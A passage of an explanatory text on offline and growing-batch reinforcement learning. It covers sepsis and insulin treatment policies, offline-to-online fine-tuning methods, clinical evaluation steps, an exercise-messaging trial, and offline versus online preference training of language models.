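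The AI Clinician used a minimum number of records. Sun and Tang instead used a version of BCQ that works with probabilities:

1. A model estimates how likely clinicians would be to choose each of the 25 actions for this patient.
2. The program removes every action whose probability is below a threshold.
3. It recommends the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

A minimum number of records and a minimum probability can exclude different actions. In a state with 2,000 recorded decisions, an action with five records passes the AI Clinician's rule, but a 1% threshold would remove it because it makes up only 0.25% of the decisions. In a state with 20 decisions, an action recorded once makes up 5% and would pass the 1% threshold, although one patient is very little evidence.

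The model of the clinicians also matters. Sun and Tang compared a neural network with a simpler model that looks up the most similar recorded patients. The estimated value of the trained policies fell below that of the clinicians in 7 of 32 comparisons with the simpler model and in 12 with the neural network. They also used the simpler model in the evaluation, which may have favoured the policies trained with it.

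A policy restricted to recorded actions can still differ greatly from clinical practice. For example, it could always choose an action that clinicians choose only 5% of the time. Sun and Tang found that their learned policies chose actions in substantially different proportions from clinicians, and they acknowledge that this may limit the policies' clinical use. The restriction also does not correct for confounding, so the estimated value of even a common treatment can be misleading.

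### Offering several treatments

When several treatments have similar estimated values, a program can show them all and let the clinician choose. For example, it could list every action whose Q-value is within a margin $\zeta$ of the best:

$$\{a : Q(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - \zeta\}$$

Small differences between Q-values are often due to chance, so a single recommendation can seem more certain than the records justify. The clinician may also know something missing from the records, such as an allergy or the patient's wishes. Gottesman and colleagues suggest showing several options with a level of confidence for each.

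Listing several actions also makes evaluation easier. In the earlier example of 20,000 stays with ten decisions each, only about 20 stays were usable when the policy recommended one action and clinicians agreed with it half the time. If the policy instead lists enough actions to cover 80% of the clinicians' choices, and clinicians choose among the listed actions in their usual proportions, about 2,150 stays are usable.

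The margin has to be small because losses can add up over a stay. If each choice can lose up to 2 points, ten choices can lose up to 20. The list also depends on accurate Q-values, so a harmful treatment could still appear on it if its value is overestimated.

### Warning of states with little hope

A program can also look for treatments to avoid, rather than for the best treatment. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues took this approach in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021). A dead end is a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows.

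Suppose death gives a reward of −1, everything else gives 0, and there is no discounting. The optimal Q-value of a treatment is then minus the lowest probability of death achievable after it. If a treatment leads to a dead end with probability 0.7, its value is −0.7 or lower. A policy can limit the danger by choosing each treatment with a probability of at most $1 + Q(s,a)$, which is at most 30% for this treatment. If all treatments in a state have values close to −1, the program can warn the staff that recovery is unlikely.

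This approach uses the many deaths in the records, which show more about what to avoid than what would have worked. But gaps affect it too. Suppose all 40 recorded patients in some state received one of three treatments and died. Perhaps nothing could have saved them, or perhaps a fourth treatment would have. The records fit both explanations, so a warning is a reason to look more closely at a patient, not proof that treatment is futile. If doctors stopped treating patients because of such warnings, more of those patients would die, and later records would seem to confirm the warnings.

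### Treating drugs separately

Many of the gaps in the sepsis records concern particular combinations of doses. One way to fill them is to estimate a separate contribution for each drug and add the two:

$$Q(s, a_{\text{fluid}}, a_{\text{vaso}}) = q_1(s, a_{\text{fluid}}) + q_2(s, a_{\text{vaso}})$$

Each state then needs 10 numbers instead of 25. An average state has 263 decisions, or about 53 for each fluid level, compared with 10.5 for each combination.

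Suppose 50% of patients in some state survive without fluids or a vasopressor, 60% with fluids alone and 65% with a vasopressor alone. Fluids add 10 percentage points and the vasopressor adds 15, so the formula predicts that 75% would survive with both, even if no patient received both.

The prediction is correct only if each drug's effect does not depend on the dose of the other. In a treatment with several steps, this must also hold for all later effects. This is doubtful in sepsis. Komorowski and colleagues note in their reply that norepinephrine can draw blood out of the veins and back into circulation, which can make extra fluid unnecessary. Fluids would then help patients less if they also receive norepinephrine, and the true survival with both might be 65% instead of 75%. Checking this would require records of patients who received both drugs, and those records are missing.

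## What changes when some new data may be collected?

Once a learner may collect some new data, it can test values that it could previously only guess. A few rounds of collection, each with a fixed policy that someone has approved in advance, can make this possible even if the learner isn't free to change its behaviour after every step.

In each round of growing-batch learning, an organisation trains a policy on all the data collected so far, applies it unchanged to a group of people, such as patients or customers, and adds the new trajectories to the data. Laroche and Tachet des Combes argue that most practical problems have this form, because organisations rarely update a policy only once. Their examples are dialogue systems, crop management and drug treatment.

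### What a few rounds can achieve

The combination lock with five states and 25 actions per state shows how much a few rounds of data collection can help. Only one sequence of five actions earns the reward, and any wrong action leads to a dead end. The table shows how many episodes are enough to open any such lock if the learner must choose all the sequences for a round before that round starts.

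| Rounds | Episodes in total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,765,625 |
| 2 | 16,250 |
| 3 | 1,275 |
| 5 | 125 |

With two rounds, the learner first tries all 625 ways of choosing the first two actions. In the second round, it starts every episode with the pair that worked and tries all 15,625 ways of choosing the other three. With five rounds, it finds one action per round. A learner that can change its plan after every episode needs up to 121 episodes, so five rounds give almost the full benefit. Random outcomes would raise all these numbers, since the learner would have to repeat each trial.

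Normally, 124 of the 125 episodes still reach a dead end, because in the first four rounds even an episode that finds the next right action usually goes wrong at a later step. Working in rounds reduces the number of episodes but doesn't make any single episode safer, so whoever approves a round also has to decide which actions are safe enough to try.

Too much caution causes a different problem. In the two-dose example, a pessimistic learner gives everyone the drug. The next round contains only records of the drug, so the high dose remains unknown however many rounds follow. Laroche and Tachet des Combes regard single-batch learning as short-sighted when more rounds are to come, because it ignores how the current policy affects the data collected later.

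They also study what happens when people's experience determines how many join the next round. If each participant brings in one new participant or fewer on average, the process eventually runs out of people, unless each brings in exactly one every time. Starting with 100 people, an average of 0.9 leaves about 35 after ten rounds, while 1.1 gives about 259. Even with an average above one, bad luck in the early rounds can end the process. They recommend running several policies side by side, including a safe older one, to control the risk while still learning.

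### Why fine-tuning can first make an agent worse

In robotics and games, researchers often train an agent on a batch and then let it continue learning in the environment. This is called *offline-to-online fine-tuning*. The agent's performance often drops below its starting level before it improves.

Lee, Seo and colleagues (*Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, 2021) trained the simulated runner HalfCheetah with CQL on records of moderately good running. They then fine-tuned it with soft actor-critic, an ordinary online algorithm. When they used only new data, the average return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000. The agent had reached states missing from the batch, where its Q-values were wrong. Bootstrapping spread those errors, and the policy got worse before new experience could correct them.

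Putting old and new data in one store and sampling uniformly from it avoided the early drop but made learning slow. If the store holds a million old transitions and 1,000 new ones, only about one in four mini-batches of 256 contains a new transition.

A second cause is that pessimistic values can be much lower than real returns. Suppose a pessimistic method values the drug in the two-dose example at 3 instead of 6, and fluids followed by the low dose at 2 instead of 5. The ranking is correct, so the policy gives the drug. Online, the agent tries fluids once, receives 5 and raises their value to 5. Fluids now look better than the drug, so the agent switches to the worse treatment. It switches back only after it tries the drug again and receives 6.

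Removing all pessimism can make fine-tuning fail. Lee, Seo and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting policy with two different Q-functions, one from CQL and one from fitted Q-evaluation, which has no pessimism. When the records came from random behaviour, which covered the actions well, fine-tuning worked about equally well with both. When the records came from more skilled policies, fine-tuning without pessimism ruined the good starting policy, and its average return fell to zero at one point.

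### Balanced replay with a pessimistic ensemble

To fix both the sampling and the values, Lee, Seo and colleagues proposed the following method.

1. Train several CQL agents on the batch.
2. Average their Q-values, and merge their policies into one. The merged policy varies its actions more where the agents disagree.
3. Let the merged agent act, and store its new transitions alongside the old ones.
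4. Train another network to estimate the ratio $w(s,a) = d^{\text{on}}(s,a)/d^{\text{off}}(s,a)$, which compares how common a state-action pair is in the new data and in the batch.
5. Draw transitions for training with probability proportional to $w$, and update the agent with soft actor-critic.

Suppose one kind of transition makes up 0.1% of the batch and 2% of the new data, so $w = 20$. Another makes up 1% of the batch and 0.1% of the new data, so $w = 0.1$. The method draws each transition of the first kind 200 times as often as each of the second. It therefore mostly reuses old records that resemble the agent's current behaviour and rarely uses the rest.

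Step 5 leaves out CQL's penalty, so the pessimism fades as new data arrive. Averaging several Q-functions protects against one of them overestimating an unfamiliar action, though it helps less if they all overestimate the same action. Lee, Seo and colleagues report that their method learned faster and reached better final performance than the methods they compared it with, both in simulated walking and in robot manipulation from camera images. They ran each method four times in the walking tasks.

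### Cal-QL and RLPD

*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) corrects the scale of the values before fine-tuning begins. It changes CQL's penalty to

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V_{\text{ref}}(s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_b}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big]$$

where $V_{\text{ref}}(s)$ is a reference value, usually an estimate of the return that the behaviour policy obtained from state $s$. Once an action's value falls below the reference, lowering it further no longer reduces the penalty.

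In the two-dose example, the clinicians averaged 5.5 at admission, so the penalty gives no reason to push the drug's estimated value below 5.5. A return of 5 from fluids then can't make fluids look better than the drug. Cal-QL keeps the useful doubt about unfamiliar actions without valuing familiar ones below what clinicians already achieve. Nakamoto and colleagues report that Cal-QL outperformed earlier methods on 9 of 11 fine-tuning tasks.

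*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) skips training on the batch beforehand. Its method, RLPD, works like this:

1. Start with an untrained agent and keep the batch in a separate store.
2. Let the agent act, and build each mini-batch from half old and half new transitions.
3. Apply layer normalisation to the Q-networks, which limits how far values can grow away from the data.
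4. Train a large ensemble of Q-networks, with many updates for each step in the environment.

Ball and colleagues report that RLPD performs up to 2.5 times as well as earlier approaches. RLPD doesn't start with a good policy that further training could make worse, but its first actions are close to random. This is acceptable in a simulator but rules the method out for drug dosing.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, found that an agent no longer needs the old records after batch training. Their agent first acts for a short time with its batch-trained policy unchanged, then learns from this new data with an ordinary online algorithm. They report faster learning and better final performance than methods that keep the batch. The warm-up resembles one round of growing-batch learning, because data collected with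 a fixed policy expose errors in its values before the policy changes.

### The steps from records to patients

A hospital cannot accept even a temporary drop in performance, so a learned treatment policy has to earn permission to influence care gradually.

| Step | Who chooses the treatment | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Clinicians, who don't see the advice | Whether the program works on live data and how often it disagrees with clinicians | What would happen if someone followed the advice |
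| Expert review | Clinicians, while experts rate the advice | Whether the advice looks reasonable | Whether it is better than the experts think |
| Supervised use | Clinicians, after seeing the advice | Whether they accept it, and whether common harms occur | How the same patients would have done without it |
| Randomised trial | Clinicians, with or without the program's advice as chance decides | The average effect on patients | Effects too rare or too small for the size of the trial |

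Silent running produces new records, but clinicians still choose every treatment, so in the two-dose example it would never produce a record of the high dose. New treatments can enter the records only once supervised use begins, when a clinician accepts advice that differs from usual practice.

### Insulin dosing: the furthest along this path

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained RL-DITR, an insulin-dosing program for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, on the records of 12,981 patients in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. One part of the program predicts how a patient's blood glucose will respond to insulin. The other learns which doses to give by trying them against those predictions and by imitating the doses clinicians gave in the records.

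On held-out records, its doses differed from the clinicians' by 1.10 units on average, which shows that it learned to dose like them but doesn't show that its doses were better. The researchers then asked 15 physicians to choose doses for 40 past patients, and compared the physicians' and the system's doses with those of an expert panel.

| Who chose the dose | Average difference from the panel |
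|---|---|
| Physicians with 1–3 years of experience | 1.46 units |
| Physicians with 4–7 years | 1.27 units |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 units |
| Physicians with 8–20 years | 0.95 units |

In a blinded comparison using patients from another hospital, experts preferred the program's plan to the treating physician's in 64% of cases, and in 66% when they repeated the review. Endocrinologists then assessed the program's advice at the bedside for 20 patients and adopted 77.5% of its plans at the second of two reviews.

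Finally, 16 patients received insulin under the program's guidance for five days, and physicians adopted 90.2% of its recommendations. Average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. The share of time within the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while time below the range stayed at just over 1%. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, which is blood sugar low enough to require clinical intervention.

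This is prospective evidence, but the trial had no comparison group. The patients had entered hospital to improve their glucose control, and their doctors would have adjusted their insulin anyway, so nobody can tell from the trial how much of the improvement came from the program. Sixteen patients are also too few to rule out serious harm. Even if each patient had a one in six risk of severe hypoglycaemia, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no case among 16. Wang, Liu and colleagues call for a large randomised trial at several hospitals.

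### What doctors do with unsafe advice

Later work on the AI Clinician, the 2018 sepsis program, has concentrated on safety. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment as part of a safety assessment of the program. If clinicians make the final decision, safety also depends on whether they notice bad advice.

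Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested this with 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward. Each treated a mannequin in six scenarios, first choosing doses of fluid and vasopressor and then seeing a recommendation. Four recommendations were safe and two were dangerously high or low. The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, so the experiment measured the physicians' behaviour, not the quality of the AI Clinician.

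Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe advice rises to 92% if we include cases where they asked for a senior opinion. That leaves about 6 of 76 unsafe recommendations that nobody stopped or questioned, even though the errors were extreme. Smaller errors would probably be harder to catch. Physicians looked more at the screen when the advice was unsafe, but didn't look more at the patient's chart or monitor to check it.

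If doctors also turn down nearly a third of good, safe recommendations, a trial will show less benefit than the policy could achieve, and the new records will contain fewer of the treatments the researchers wanted to test.

### The vasopressin study: large but retrospective

The largest recent study in sepsis, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025), contains no prospective evidence. It examined when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. The study used data from 3,608 patients in California to learn a rule for deciding each hour whether to start vasopressin, then tested the rule on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

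| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start of vasopressin (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time after the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |

Weighted importance sampling favoured the rule. A separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients found lower odds of death when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, an odds ratio of 0.81 over the whole stay would reduce this to about 35%.

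The result depends on some of the researchers' choices. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its interval included 1. The association was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that a hidden factor could explain the whole association if it were linked to both death and care that matched the rule by a risk ratio of about 1.46. Unrecorded differences in severity could easily be that large. The records also provide little evidence about timing, because among 2,362 patients for whom both the rule and the clinicians chose vasopressin, only 14% received it in the hour that the rule recommended.

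*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, considers the benefit larger than earlier evidence suggests. In randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the relative risk of death was 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). Those trials don't rule out a larger benefit from better timing, and the guide cites some weaker evidence that timing matters.

A randomised trial can test part of this idea without using the learned rule. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho each alternate between two policies. One recommends starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and the other when it reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. If the lower threshold saves lives, that would support earlier treatment in general, but not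 the learned rule's hour-by-hour choices for individual patients.

A trial of the rule itself, randomising individual patients, would need about 1,470 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35% at the usual 5% significance level.

Retrospective comparisons can look convincing because of their size, even when few patients received the recommended treatment. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* (Higgins, Nyssen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program trained on records of 38,049 patients to choose drugs against a stomach infection. Treatment succeeded in 94.1% of patients whose doctors had chosen what the program would recommend, and in 88.1% of the others. But the first group contained only 2,988 patients, and in the external test only 128 of 7,186 patients had received the recommended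 treatment. The groups may also have differed in other ways, so the gap of six percentage points isn't necessarily the program's effect.

Reviews from 2026 suggest that these studies are typical. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective. *From Protocols to Phenotypes* finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

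### Where exploration is acceptable: exercise messages

A program that sends messages about exercise can explore much more freely. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers to four groups for 60 days. All were US adults who reported taking fewer than 8,000 steps a day.

- The control group received no messages from the study.
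- The random group received one message a day, with its theme and time chosen at random.
- The fixed group received messages based on a survey that each person had completed at the start.
- The reinforcement learning group received messages chosen by a policy that learned during the trial.

The policy had 12 actions, each combining one of six message themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, with a sending time of 6 a.m. or 3 p.m. The reward was the change in a person's steps over the next 24 hours, relative to their usual level. Every week, the researchers retrained the policy on all the data from its group, checked it on held-out data and put it back into use, much as in growing-batch learning. Because the program chose its messages with known probabilities, importance sampling didn't require estimating the behaviour policy. The paper is inconsistent about how much the program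 explored, so it's unclear whether about a quarter or three quarters of the messages were random.

The analysis included 7,711 people who met the entry conditions and had enough step data. They averaged 5,618 steps a day before the study. The table shows how many more daily steps the reinforcement learning group gained than each of the other groups.

| Compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
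| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 |
| Fixed rules | 238 | 135 |

All three differences were statistically significant in the first month, but in the second, only the difference between the learned policy and no messages was. That comparison was not among the trial's four planned main comparisons, all for month 2: random messages against none, fixed rules against random messages, the learned policy against random messages, and the learned policy against fixed rules. None of these four differences was significant. The abstract nevertheless presents the gain of 210 steps as part of the main analysis.

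The comparison with random messages is the best test of learning, because both groups received messages. Its 95% interval for month 2 runs from about −15 to 309 steps, so the learned policy may have helped, but the trial doesn't establish that it did. Lee, Hegde and colleagues suggest that the effect faded because the reward covered only the next day and didn't account for whether people would stay interested.

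A poor message may annoy someone, who can dismiss it or turn off notifications, whereas a wrong dose of vasopressor can kill within hours. Another message can also be sent the next day. The exercise program produced a daily result for each of nearly 2,000 people, but it may take weeks to find out whether one sepsis patient survived. The program's 12 actions were all messages that experts had written or checked, so choosing among them at random carried little risk. Few sets of drug doses would be safe to choose from at random.

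### Fixed and fresh answers in language-model training

Developers of language models face a similar choice between old and new data. Many models learn from human preferences, recorded as choices between two answers to the same prompt. *Offline* training uses a fixed set of these choices. In *online* training, the model writes new answers, people or another program judge them, and the model learns from those judgments.

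In this setting, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text. Coverage means that the fixed set contains answers like those the model will give after training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common offline method, shows what can happen without it. For a preferred answer $A$ and a rejected answer $B$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

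where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose there is a third possible answer, $C$, which nobody has judged:

| Answer | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| $A$, preferred | 40% | 20% |
| $B$, rejected | 40% | 2% |
| $C$, never judged | 20% | 78% |

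The loss has fallen because $A$ is now ten times as likely as $B$, but the model usually writes $C$, which may be good or terrible. The data do not constrain $C$, just as they did not constrain the unrecorded high dose. If the model trained online, it would soon write $C$ and receive a judgement on it.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that offline methods of this kind need data covering all possible answers to be sure of finding the best policy, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of policies close to the starting model. The paper also proposes a compromise that learns preferences from the fixed pairs but uses fresh answers from the model to keep the model close to where it started. The fresh answers need no human judgements, and the method outperformed DPO in the paper's tests.

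Coverage may not fully explain the gap between online and offline training. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*, found that online training did better, but that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the difference on its own. Models trained offline became better at telling good answers from bad ones, but wrote worse answers than models trained online. Using larger models did not remove the gap.

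Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation for the advantage of online training in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Judging an answer is often simpler than writing one, so a fixed set of preferences may be enough to learn a good judge but not a good writer. Online training can then search for answers that the judge rates highly. In their experiments, the advantage disappeared when they made writing easy by asking for two-word summaries.

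Fresh answers also have a coverage problem, because a model can learn only from answers it produces. If it finds a correct solution once in 10,000 attempts on average, 100 attempts have about a 1% chance of including one. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning helped models solve more problems on the first attempt, but the original models solved more when both had many attempts at each problem. In these tests, training mainly made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce.

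The comparison with medicine is limited because a language model's transitions are known exactly, since adding a word to a text gives the longer text. Developers can also restart from any point in an answer and generate thousands of alternatives without showing them to anyone, whereas collecting new data in a hospital means treating a patient. But developers lack a reliable way to judge the alternatives. A program that learned from a fixed set of preferences may overrate unfamiliar answers, much as MOPO's simulator may overrate unrecorded treatments.
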